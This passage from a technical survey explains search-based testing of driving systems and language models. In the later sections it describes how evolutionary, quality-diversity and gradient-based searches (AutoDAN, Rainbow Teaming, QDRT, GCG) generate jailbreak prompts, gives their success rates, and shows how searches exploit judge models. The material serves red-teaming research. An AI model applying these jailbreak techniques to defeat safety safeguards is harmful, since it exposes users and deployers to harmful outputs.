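If the car drives at 10 metres per second in the original run, it should drive at 8 or less in the changed one. A speed of 9 gives a violation of 1, and a speed of 7 gives −1, which satisfies the relation. CoCoMEGA averages these values over the part of the run where the relation applies, such as when the pedestrian is close.

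The car may reach the same point at different times in the two runs, so CoCoMEGA first aligns their speeds with *dynamic time warping*. This method matches moments in the two runs to minimize the total squared difference in speed, within a limit on how far the moments can shift. It can therefore make a slowdown look smaller and exaggerate the violation. For a relation that requires the output to stay the same, it can instead hide a real difference.

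A car can violate a relation without driving badly. One relation requires the steering angle to change by no more than one degree when an obstacle becomes larger, although avoiding a larger obstacle may require more steering. To check whether the results mattered in practice, Yousefizadeh and colleagues showed 50 severe violations to three experts in driving safety. On a five-point scale, the experts' average agreement that the cases involved safety risks was between 4.1 and 4.5. Their average severity ratings ranged from 3.3 to 4.2. These were the most severe cases from ten runs, so the ratings may not apply to milder violations.

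### Did dividing the tests help CoCoMEGA?

The experiments tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines camera images with laser measurements and was then among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard. They used 13 relations in three groups:

- Five required the car to slow down by at least 20 per cent, for example at night or when a pedestrian appeared.
- Two required steady steering when the weather changed.
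- Six required steady steering when other changes occurred, for example to the speed of an obstacle.

Each method ran ten times, with 200 simulations per search. No method found a violation in the weather group. In the slowdown group, CoCoMEGA found on average 83 per cent more distinct violations than a genetic algorithm and 87 per cent more than random search, but the absolute numbers were small. With moderate requirements for severity and distance, CoCoMEGA averaged 3.8 violations, the genetic algorithm 1.8 and random search 2.1.

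Yousefizadeh and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻³¹ for the average differences. They combined several tests using Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent. These tests were not independent because they applied different severity and distance thresholds to the same ten runs per method, so the p-values greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

This comparison controls for more than the MLCSHE experiment does. The genetic algorithm's population and each of CoCoMEGA's two subpopulations had seven members, and the mutation and crossover rates were the same. But CoCoMEGA also has mechanisms to preserve variety that the standard genetic algorithm lacks. One is *fitness clearing*, which removes the scores of all but the best few among similar members of a subpopulation. CoCoMEGA also reserves a place in its archives for the fittest, then fills the rest with members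 that differ from one another as much as possible.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMEGA with and without these two mechanisms. The next table shows the average share of the five slowdown relations for which each method found a violation. The violations had to be at least 1.0 apart on the paper's distance scale.

| Minimum severity | CoCoMEGA | CoCoMEGA without the mechanisms | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
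|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 54% | 66% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 32% | 40% | 22% |

Without the mechanisms, the divided search violated fewer relations than the genetic algorithm at all three levels. With them, CoCoMEGA found 91 per cent more distinct violations than it did without them, and 83 per cent more than the genetic algorithm, so the mechanisms may account for most or all of its advantage. With only ten runs per method, the differences between the last three columns are uncertain, but they don't suggest that division alone helped. Adding the same mechanisms to the genetic algorithm would test this more directly.

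The small budget may also have disadvantaged the divided search. CoCoMEGA tests all 49 pairs in its first generation, which uses about a quarter of the simulations. The genetic algorithm can complete seven generations with that many simulations. CoCoMEGA's count of distinct violations was growing faster than the other methods' counts at the end, so it might gain more from a larger budget.

CoCoMEGA's operators also restrict what it can find. Crossover and mutation change the weather and objects in a source scenario, but not the tested car's starting state or route. Each run therefore explores at most the seven routes in its first subpopulation, even with a larger budget.

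### Searching for differences between versions

Developers retrain driving systems often, and an update can make previously safe behaviour worse. *Differential testing* runs the same test on two versions of a program and compares the results. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, an extension of CoCoMEGA that combines differential testing with metamorphic relations.

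CoCoMagic also pairs scenarios with perturbations, but both versions drive each pair. If E_old and E_new are their violations of a relation, the joint fitness is

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

If the old version satisfies the relation and the new one has a violation of 0.9, the fitness is 0.9. If both have a violation of 2, the fitness is zero, even if the behaviour is dangerous. An improvement scores the same as a decline of equal size, so developers have to check which version performed worse.

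In the experiments, the old version was the published InterFuser, and the new version was the same model retrained on additional simulated data. The researchers used 11 of CoCoMEGA's 13 relations, leaving out the two about steering in different weather.

An unrestricted search can produce traffic situations that are unlikely to occur. CoCoMagic discourages this by comparing each pair with about 800 recorded scenarios. The distance D is the smallest distance between any recorded scenario and either of the two test scenarios, the original or the changed one. If D exceeds a threshold θ, the algorithm divides the fitness by

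e^(c(D − θ)),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, for example, a pair whose distance is 0.7 above the threshold loses half its fitness. CoCoMagic can also draw its first scenarios from the recordings instead of generating them at random.

This constraint has two weaknesses as a measure of realism. Only one of the two scenarios has to resemble a recording, so a perturbation can still turn a familiar scene into an implausible one. The recordings also came from InterFuser driving in CARLA, in four towns and eight weather conditions, so they represent simulated traffic. A developer could use recordings from real cars if the simulator can reproduce them.

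CoCoMagic deals with randomness in the simulator by repeating promising tests. If the first run gives a violation above 0.2, it runs the test twice more and takes the median of the three results, so one lucky run can't produce a high score. It doesn't repeat a test whose first run happens to fall below 0.2, so it can miss some real differences.

CoCoMagic, random search and a genetic algorithm were each allowed 500 scenario evaluations. The genetic algorithm and CoCoMagic used populations of five with the same operators and rates. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that CoCoMagic found significantly more distinct and severe differences than either baseline, across a wide range of budgets and settings. As with CoCoMEGA, this shows the benefit of the whole method but not how much of it comes from division, because CoCoMagic also uses fitness clearing and varied archives.

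After the search, CoCoMagic fits a statistical model called RuleFit to the results. RuleFit builds decision trees, turns their branches into rules and keeps a small set that predicts the difference between the versions. In one illustrative rule from the paper, the difference increases by 2.5 when the car drives faster than 70 km/h in fog. Such rules can help developers decide what to investigate. But the search favors tests that produce large differences, so a rule's frequency among those tests can't be used to estimate how often its condition leads to trouble on the road.

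### How strongly the two roles interact

Dividing variables by role still separates variables that affect each other. MLCSHE's fitness function adds to this interaction by rewarding closeness to a boundary. Suppose that scenario A adds 2 percentage points to the local failure rate and scenario B adds 7, while output sequence u adds 3 and output sequence v adds 8.

| | With u | With v |
|---|---|---|
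| Scenario A | 5% | 10% |
| Scenario B | 10% | 15% |

The failure rate is additively separable, so a search for the highest rate would rank B above A and v above u, regardless of how they were paired. But MLCSHE searches for a rate of 10 per cent, so A must be paired with v and B with u. The best output sequence therefore depends on the scenario, just as the car's best arrival time depended on the pedestrian's in the crossing example.

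In CoCoMEGA, the strength of the interaction depends on why the car breaks the relation. If InterFuser never slows down at night, the change to night causes a violation in any scenario where the car is moving. The violation is then 20 per cent of the original speed, so faster scenarios always score higher. The roles hardly interact, so the search can improve each separately. But if InterFuser misses a pedestrian only when a parked van blocks its view, the perturbation has to place the pedestrian behind the van, in a position that depends on the scenario.

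CoCoMagic removes many of the easy cases because a change that neither version responds to produces the same violation in both, giving it zero fitness. The remaining differences probably depend more on particular combinations of scenario and perturbation. Fitness is also zero when both versions satisfy the relation, even if one comes close to breaking it. Unlike CoCoMEGA, which keeps negative violation values, CoCoMagic therefore cannot rank these near misses.

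All three methods account for interaction by pairing each part with several collaborators and keeping its best score. In the MLCSHE example, a single collaborator would suit only A or B, but an archive containing both u and v suits both. Keeping the collaborators far apart makes the archive more likely to contain both, but two output sequences can have very different bounding boxes and still affect the car in the same way. Unlike iCCEA's, these archives are built without checking whether a new collaborator changes the ranking of the parts.

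Three collaborators can also miss rare combinations. If one perturbation in ten exposes a fault in a given scenario, three chosen at random will all fail to expose it 73 per cent of the time.

The first generation provides data for measuring the interaction. CoCoMEGA, for example, tests each of seven perturbations in each of seven scenarios, giving 49 pairs. If the perturbations rank in nearly the same order in every scenario, one or two collaborators may be enough. If the order changes often, the search needs a larger archive or some steps that change both roles together. The MLCSHE and CoCoMEGA experiments do not include this analysis, although it would require no extra simulations.

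## Subpopulations of prompts for language models

Unlike an image or a driving scenario, a prompt (the text that a user gives a language model) has no fixed list of variables for a search to divide. Searches over prompts still use subpopulations, but mostly to preserve different kinds of complete prompts rather than to evolve the parts of one prompt.

Most of this work is *red teaming*, or testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. The model is usually required to refuse harmful requests or avoid toxic language. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

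### What changes when the candidate is text

Pixel 137 occupies the same place in every candidate image, so a search can assign it to a group and leave it there. A word's position in a prompt can change, because inserting one word at the start makes the fifth word the sixth. The genetic algorithm in the first section cut two images at the same point and swapped their ends, but doing this with two sentences usually produces nonsense.

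Many searches therefore use a language model to vary the prompts. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, in which one language model rephrases a prompt, the tested model answers it, and an external classifier scores the answer's toxicity. Human raters found the resulting prompts natural. In *ToxSearch* (2025), Shelar and Desell compared several ways of varying prompts. Replacing single words gave the best balance between yield and consistency, while rewriting whole prompts gave more variable results and more refusals.

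The size of a change to a text is hard to control. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) includes some of the prompts its search produced from harmless questions. One paraphrase of a question about using meditation to control emotions kept the topic but replaced "control" with "manipulate". A synonym operator changed "vaccinated" to "pollute" in a question about measles, which left a broken sentence. One crossover joined two questions end to end.

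Fitness must also be measured differently, because the tested model returns text instead of a score. A classifier can rate the response between 0 and 1, or a *judge model*, a language model instructed to evaluate responses, can label it as harmful or not. Each query then runs at least two models. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may cause a failure on one run and not on the next.

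### Why words cannot be improved one at a time

Suppose a search looks for the most favourable review of the form "The soup was ___ ___", and a classifier gives these invented scores:

| | good | bad |
|---|---|---|
| very | +2 | −2 |
| not | −1 | +1 |

Replacing "not" with "very" raises the score by 3 when the next word is "good" and lowers it by 3 when the next word is "bad", so the effect of the first word depends on the second. Starting from "not bad", changing either word alone lowers the score, but changing both gives the best review, "very good". A search that puts each word in its own group would therefore get stuck at "not bad", as the divided search did with the aircraft rule.

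Grouping the two words would help, but the tester would have to find such groups again for every new sentence. Interacting words can also be far apart, as when the last sentence of a prompt refers to the first. A language model that rewrites the prompt can avoid this problem because it changes several words together.

### Parts of a prompt and kinds of prompt

A species or an archive cell holds complete prompts, which can be evaluated without collaborators, unlike the members of a subpopulation in cooperative coevolution. Dividing a population into species is meant to stop one successful prompt and its variants from taking over the population. Each species still searches the whole space.

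*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) partly resembles cooperative coevolution. It treats a prompt as a combination of sentences and each sentence as a combination of words. The population starts as reworded versions of one handwritten jailbreak. Fitness is the log-probability that the tested model begins its answer by agreeing to the request, so the search needs the model's word probabilities but not its gradients.

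In each cycle, the algorithm first works on words. A word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged with the word's score from the previous cycle. The highest-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The algorithm then works on sentences. It keeps the fittest prompts unchanged, and it swaps whole sentences between others or has a language model reword them.

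Scoring a word by the prompts it appears in resembles credit assignment, with the rest of each prompt as the collaborator. But AutoDAN has no separate subpopulations of words or sentences and doesn't choose collaborators. Averages can also hide interactions between words. If the population held all four soup reviews, "very" and "not" would both have an average score of zero.

Liu and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests on three open models and had a language model check whether each response really answered the request.

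| Tested model | Sentence level only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5% | 65.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| Guanaco 7B | 94.6% | 93.7% |

The word level helped on the most resistant model, but the success rate with it was slightly lower on the other two. On Llama 2, starting from the handwritten jailbreak added 14 percentage points and rewording by a language model added 16, both more than the word level added. These models date from 2023, so the rates are of historical interest.

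### An archive of different prompts

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, preserves variety with a grid called an archive. The tester chooses features that describe a candidate, such as topic and length, and each cell of the grid stores the fittest candidate found with one combination of features. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored candidate at random.
2. It alters the candidate and scores the result.
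3. It finds the cell that matches the new candidate's features.
4. It stores the new candidate if the cell is empty or its occupant is less fit.

The search compares each candidate only with the prompt already in its cell, so a strong prompt about one topic cannot displace a weaker one about another. This approach is called *quality-diversity* search because it looks for a varied set of strong candidates instead of a single best one.

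*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to prompts. In a harmless version, the search looked for trivia questions that a small model answered wrongly, and divided them into cells by topic, question word and length. It filled 97 per cent of the cells when it reused stored questions, compared with 90 per cent when it wrote each question from scratch.

For safety testing, Rainbow Teaming uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. It first chooses a destination cell, favouring cells with weak prompts, and a language model then rewrites a stored prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compares the tested model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the less safe response stays in the cell. After 2,000 iterations, as scored by GPT-4, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive succeeded against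 Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 per cent succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

A version that altered prompts only within their own cells did worse on Llama 2. The cells keep different prompts separate, but the search benefits from using ideas from one cell in another.

The number of filled cells in an archive is weak evidence of variety, because one prompt may work in many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard a new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with its parent. They measured variety by self-BLEU, which rises with the overlap between prompts in the archive. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92 to 99 per cent, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79.

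They also trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. The success rate of 300 other attack prompts from the same method fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39 per cent. Testing only with old prompts would have greatly overstated the improvement.

### Dividing attack styles among several models

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train models to write the prompts instead of evolving them directly. Their method, QDRT, uses four attackers based on GPT-2 and divides 11 attack styles among them. Every attacker covers all 14 risk categories, so the archive has 154 cells (11 × 14).

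QDRT trains the attackers by reinforcement learning. Each attacker must write a prompt with a given style and category, and its reward is the product of three probabilities from judge models: that the response is unsafe, that the response belongs to the requested category, and that the prompt has the requested style. Training lasts 5,000 steps, and every 400 steps QDRT reassigns the styles, favouring those each attacker already produces most.

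The next table gives averages over five runs. *QD-Score* is the sum of the toxicity of the best prompt in each cell, so its maximum is 154. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a prompt. GFlowNets trains a single attacker.

| Tested model | QDRT | GFlowNets | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 102.2, 96% | 80.2, 74% | 32.1, 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.9, 98% | 77.0, 75% | 53.2, 66% |
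| Qwen2.5 7B | 130.2, 98% | 101.3, 80% | 60.0, 46% |

QDRT's lead over GFlowNets comes mainly from filling more cells. On Llama, dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets. QDRT's average is slightly lower on Gemma and slightly higher on Qwen. A cell counts as covered no matter how weak its prompt is.

Dividing the styles among many attackers does not seem essential. On Gemma, QDRT scored well above GFlowNets even with two attackers (91.3, compared with 93.9 for four and 99.6 for eight). Much of the lead probably came from rewards for producing the requested style and category, and from a memory that stores training examples by cell. In a simpler experiment, adding each of these raised both measures.

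### Searching a fixed set of attack choices

Two 2026 studies by Subhadip Mitra use MAP-Elites to search over a small set of choices instead of free text. Each candidate specifies an attack strategy, such as role play, and a way of encoding the text. Templates turn these choices into a prompt. The search therefore has fixed variables again, but it can't find prompts that the templates can't produce, much as a coarse grid excludes fine patterns in images.

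*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) tested models from four developers. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models.

| | Four developers | Four Gemma generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tested models | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral-small-2 | Gemma 1 to 4, with 7 to 31 billion parameters |
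| Archive features | strategy, encoding, prompt length | strategy, encoding, harm category |
| Cells | 216 | 288 |
| Budget per search | 30 candidates for 30 generations (20 for Devstral) | 50 candidates for 200 generations |
| Judge | list of refusal phrases | Llama 3.1 8B |

The first study scored fitness from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The best fitness found was 1.0 for Devstral (which had no dedicated safety training), 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and 0.4 for Claude. On Claude, every strategy's best result was an ambiguous answer that scored 0.4, so selection could not favor one strategy over another. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells.

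These fitness values provide little evidence about harm, because every prompt used the same generic placeholder request and a response could count as compliant without containing anything dangerous. All the models except Devstral are also several generations old.

The Gemma study ran each search three times and measured success as the share of archive entries with a harmful response. The second row below counts any response that was not a refusal. The last row gives the share of harmful responses to 400 standard test prompts, without evolution.

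| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| No refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful response without evolution | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. But with three runs per model, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided permutation test is 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The gap between the first and last rows also overstates the benefit of evolution, because each archive entry is the best of about 35 attempts on average, while each standard prompt had only one.

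Prompts that drew a harmful response from one generation of model rarely did so from another. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other three models, only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the prompts produced a harmful response. In Rainbow Teaming, about half of the prompts transferred on average, but the rate ranged from 1 to 93 per cent depending on the pair of models.

### Species instead of a grid

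The tester has to choose an archive's features in advance. Species instead form from the similarity between prompts, so they depend on how the algorithm measures similarity and how it uses those measurements to group the prompts. The 2026 study by Shelar and Desell compared two similarity measures and two grouping methods.

The first measure uses MiniLM, a small network that represents each prompt as 384 numbers. The dissimilarity of two prompts is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between their representations. The second uses a network that estimates the probability that one text implies another. The dissimilarity is 1 minus the average of the probabilities that each prompt implies the other. For example, "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop opens at ten" should be close by the first measure but far apart by the second, because neither implies the other.

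Both ways of forming species treat two prompts as similar if their dissimilarity is at most about 0.10. In *leader-follower* grouping, the fittest member leads the species, and a new prompt can join only if it is similar to the leader. *Incremental DBSCAN* joins prompts through chains of similar neighbours. If prompts A and B differ by 0.08, B and C by 0.08, and A and C by 0.15, DBSCAN can put all three in one species, but a species led by A would exclude C.

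Chains led DBSCAN to group unrelated prompts when it used the implication measure. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, it put 96 per cent of the grouped prompts into one species, and 81 per cent of all grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. With MiniLM, it formed 167 species, and fewer than 2 per cent of the prompts were off-topic.

The main experiment ran every combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. All runs started from the same 50 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B was the model being tested and also wrote the new prompts, and OpenAI's moderation service scored each response for illicit content. Parents normally came from the same species, but the algorithm could mix species when progress stalled. The fitness column shows the median, across the ten runs, of the average fitness of the best 50 prompts.

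| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median number of species | Share of grouped prompts in the largest | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Leader-follower | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| MiniLM | DBSCAN | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader-follower | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication | DBSCAN | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | – | 0.60 |

DBSCAN had the higher median with both measures, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. The estimated difference between DBSCAN and leader-follower was 0.050 with MiniLM (95 per cent interval −0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with the implication measure (−0.004 to 0.315). The two methods also differ in which prompts they keep as possible parents, so even a clear difference would not show that the grouping caused it.

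Configurations with more species did not reliably produce more varied strong prompts. Shelar and Desell measured variety as the average dissimilarity among the best 50 prompts, using a third network that was not used to form the species. Variety declined during the search in every configuration. DBSCAN formed fewer species than leader-follower with both measures, but its best prompts were slightly more varied with MiniLM and slightly less varied with the implication measure. The intervals for both differences in variety included zero.

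The topics of the fittest prompts differed more clearly. Among prompts and species with fitness above 0.9, MiniLM with DBSCAN had 21 species covering 20 topics. The implication measure with DBSCAN had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were on one topic. This comparison somewhat favours MiniLM, because each species counts once however many near copies it contains, while each ungrouped prompt counts separately.

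### How a search exploits the judge

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores highest, including harmless responses that the judge wrongly considers harmful. Suppose a judge makes this mistake on 2 per cent of harmless responses, and the search tries 35 prompts for each cell. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in a cell is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%.

About half of the archive could then appear to be failures even if the tested model never failed. Systematic errors are worse because the search can find a kind of response that misleads the judge and produce more like it.

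The fitness rule in the speciation study allows this kind of error. It multiplies the moderation score by 0.85 if the response is a refusal. If a refusal scored 0.9 because it described the crime, it would have a fitness of 0.765 and still beat a compliant response that scored 0.7. The rule also recognises only refusals of up to four sentences, so a longer one would not be penalised.

Success criteria can also be too generous. The first version of the Gemma study counted every non-refusal as a success. The second version also required the judge to label the response harmful, which lowered success rates to between a third and a half of their earlier values and lowered the rates for replayed prompts by a factor of 6 to 16.

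Rainbow Teaming compares two responses directly. This avoids one weakness of numerical scores, which can't distinguish a better prompt from one that already has the top score. The judge votes several times with the responses in different orders. It can still prefer the wrong response, so people or models that did not guide the search need to check the final prompts.

Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 responses and found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In a separate search for prompts that produced insecure code or help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge marked every archive entry as a success, whereas human experts accepted 80 to 94 per cent. Domain experts confirmed that EvoTox's prompts produced more toxic responses than the original prompts.

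Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, review 52 high-scoring responses from the Gemma study. Of the 46 that the original judge had rated harmful, it rated 34 (74 per cent) harmful too. The two judges agreed on 96 per cent of refusals but only weakly on harm, with a kappa of 0.15 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Reviewing high-scoring responses is a stricter check than reviewing random ones, because selecting for high scores concentrates the original judge's errors among them.

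After their search, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge of attack styles with an independent model, and QDRT stayed ahead on all three tested models. But they kept the original toxicity scores, so this check could not detect prompts that had exploited the toxicity judge.

### Cooperating parts of a prompt

None of the prompt searches described here divides a prompt among cooperating subpopulations. AutoDAN comes closest, but it evolves complete prompts. QDRT divides attack styles among its attackers, and each attacker writes whole prompts. Mitra's candidates would be easy to split into strategies and encodings, but a search could try all 36 combinations.

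Division might be more useful for longer inputs whose parts have separate roles. For example, a search that tests a model on questions about documents could keep documents in one subpopulation and questions in another. The two roles would interact strongly, because a question is useful only with a relevant document.

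## Comparison with gradient-based search

A tester who has a network's weights can calculate which way to change each input variable instead of finding out by trial and error. The *gradient* lists how fast the fitness changes when each variable increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

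By a common estimate, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient takes about as much as three queries, however many variables the input has. A tester without the weights can approximate the gradient by *finite differences*, running the original input once and then running it again with each variable raised slightly in turn. This takes n + 1 queries for n variables, or 150,529 for a 224 × 224 colour image. ZOO uses two queries per variable, so a full gradient on Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries, according to Alzantot and colleagues. ZOO therefore updates only a few variables at a time.

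### Projected gradient descent

For images, the standard gradient-based method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and repeats the step

x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇F(x))).

Here ∇F(x) is the gradient of the fitness and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1, 0 or −1, and clipping returns any value outside the limit to the nearest allowed value. The method's name includes "descent" because most papers minimise a loss, the negative of fitness. An older version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full allowed size.

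The method uses the gradient's signs because, under an L∞ limit, a linear fitness is highest when every variable is at the better end of its range. In the four-pixel classifier, the fitness is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.6, so the gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2). A step of 0.1 along these signs changes the pixels by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and raises the fitness from −0.6 to +0.2. PGD reaches this candidate, the best in the allowed set, with one gradient computation. The genetic algorithm needed six queries and a lucky mutation to reach +0.1.

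### GCG and the problem of discrete tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zou and colleagues' *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG, 2023) gets a gradient for these discrete units by representing each position in the text as a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The model can process fractions in this list as mixtures of tokens, so every entry has a derivative. GCG uses these derivatives to change a short string of tokens until the model is likely to begin its response in a chosen way.

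With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token. One backward pass estimates the effect of all of them. However, each estimate is based on a tiny move towards the new token, so it can be wrong for the full replacement. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way changes the fitness by 3t − 4t². The derivative at the start is +3, which suggests an improvement, but the full replacement lowers the fitness by 1.

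GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of replacements, then tests some of them with ordinary queries and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 steps of 512 queries each for 20 tokens, or 256,000 queries. Computing the 500 gradients takes about as much compute as 1,500 queries, less than 1 per cent of the total. In effect, GCG is an evolutionary search with one parent and 512 children per generation, with mutations drawn from the gradient-based shortlist.

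GCG replaces one token at a time, so it also resembles a divided search with one variable per group. Even with exact gradients, a search that accepts only improvements would get stuck at "not bad" in the soup review example. GCG can get past such a point only by accepting a worse score for a step or by changing several tokens at once, as some later versions do.

GCG chooses tokens, but a deployed system receives text and splits it into tokens again. The new tokens can differ from the ones GCG chose, which can undo the effect. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) therefore reject any replacement that changes the tokens when they are converted to text and back.

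### Estimating a gradient from samples

Some black-box methods estimate the gradient from a limited number of queries. Qiu and colleagues call evolution strategies essentially gradient-based because they do this implicitly. A simple version draws k random directions u₁, …, u_k of length 1 and measures the slope of the fitness along each:

sᵢ = (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x)) / σ.

It then moves in the direction s₁u₁ + … + s_ku_k, weighting each random direction by how much it helped. This takes k + 1 queries.

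Suppose the four-pixel classifier is tested along two perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The slopes along them are 1 and 4, so the estimated gradient is (2.5, −1.5, 2.5, −1.5). The true gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2), and the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.97, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The estimate is nearly correct after three queries only because the second direction happened to suit this classifier.

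If the k directions are perpendicular to each other, the estimate is the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace they span. A random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/n of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(k/n). The table applies this formula to a 224 × 224 colour image. The last column shows how much longer, in L2, a change along the estimate must be than a change along the true gradient to raise a linear fitness by the same amount.

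| Random directions | Cosine | Relative length of change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 1 |

A cosine of 0.08 means that the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, but an attack can still succeed with it because an L∞ limit allows a large total change. If all the derivatives are the same size and the search uses the sign of the estimate, about 53 per cent of the pixel values move the right way and the rest move the wrong way. The net gain is 6.5 per cent of what the exact signs would give. With a limit of 0.05, the full change has an L2 length of 19.4, and it changes a linear fitness as much as a step of about 1.3 along the true gradient. The network fails if the boundary is closer than that. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, random noise on a coarse grid was often enough to make the network fail at this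 limit, so for many images the search evidently needs little precision to reach the boundary.

Errors also cancel over several steps. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the sum of ten independent estimates, each from 1,000 directions, has a cosine of about 0.25 with the gradient. Drawing the directions from a grid with 3,072 variables also helps, because 1,000 directions then give a cosine of 0.57 with the part of the gradient that the grid can represent.

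Within an L∞ limit, the search needs only the sign of each derivative. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for a linear classifier, one query per variable is enough to find that sign, because if raising a value moves the input away from misclassification, lowering it must move the input closer. For nonlinear networks, DeepSearch repeats the procedure from the new image.

Approximate gradients can be useful even to a tester who has the weights. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradients with predicted ones, which take less time to produce. The resulting strings worked much better than random strings, but random strings are a weak baseline because they involve no search. The comparison shows that the predictions carry some information, but not that they beat a gradient-free search.

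### Interaction and narrow valleys

A gradient step changes all the variables at once, so it needs no groups or collaborators. But each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one variable while the others stay fixed, so the gradient by itself contains no information about how variables interact.

The valley function x² + y² + 2ρxy shows the consequence. Its gradient is (2x + 2ρy, 2y + 2ρx), and the best fixed step for gradient descent is half the gradient. One step then takes the point (x, y) to

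(−ρy, −ρx).

Each variable's new value is the best response to the other's old value. In this valley, gradient descent is therefore the same as a divided search that updates both groups in parallel. From (1, −1) with ρ = 0.99, each step reduces the error by 1 per cent, so it takes 459 steps to bring the error down to 1 per cent of its starting value. The search that updated the variables in turn needed 230 cycles.

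Gradient descent needs less computation here. Each step takes as much as three queries, so 459 steps are equivalent to 1,377 queries, compared with 9,200 for two subpopulations of 20. The computation per step, measured in queries, stays the same if the problem has 150,000 variables instead of two. CMA-ES needs far fewer steps than plain gradient descent once it has learned the valley's shape, but learning the shape is practical only in small spaces.

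Gradient search can also escape some points where a divided search stalls. For example, suppose the fitness is min(x, y) and both variables are 0. A gradient step does not have to improve the fitness immediately, so it may raise x first. This makes y the smaller variable, so the next step raises y.

In other cases, the gradient does not help. The two-pixel network with the fitness −0.05 + max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 0.1) has a gradient of zero at the original image because its unit is off, so PGD would not move if it started there. This is one reason PGD starts from a random point. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, one random starting point in eight switches the unit on, and from there the gradient leads directly to the failure. By comparison, one random candidate in 32 is itself a failure.

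### Masked gradients and other obstacles

Some defences make gradients useless without removing the failures. For example, if a classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before processing it, small changes usually don't affect the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers call such gradients *masked* or obfuscated. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis of nine defences published at a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven of which relied on masked gradients to appear robust.

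Attackers can respond by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and treating it as the identity function in the backward pass. For the four-pixel classifier with rounding, this gives the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2) again, and a step of 0.1 still changes the input after rounding. This method requires knowing which component to replace. When a defence is random, attackers can average the gradient over several runs, much as GenAttack averaged its scores.

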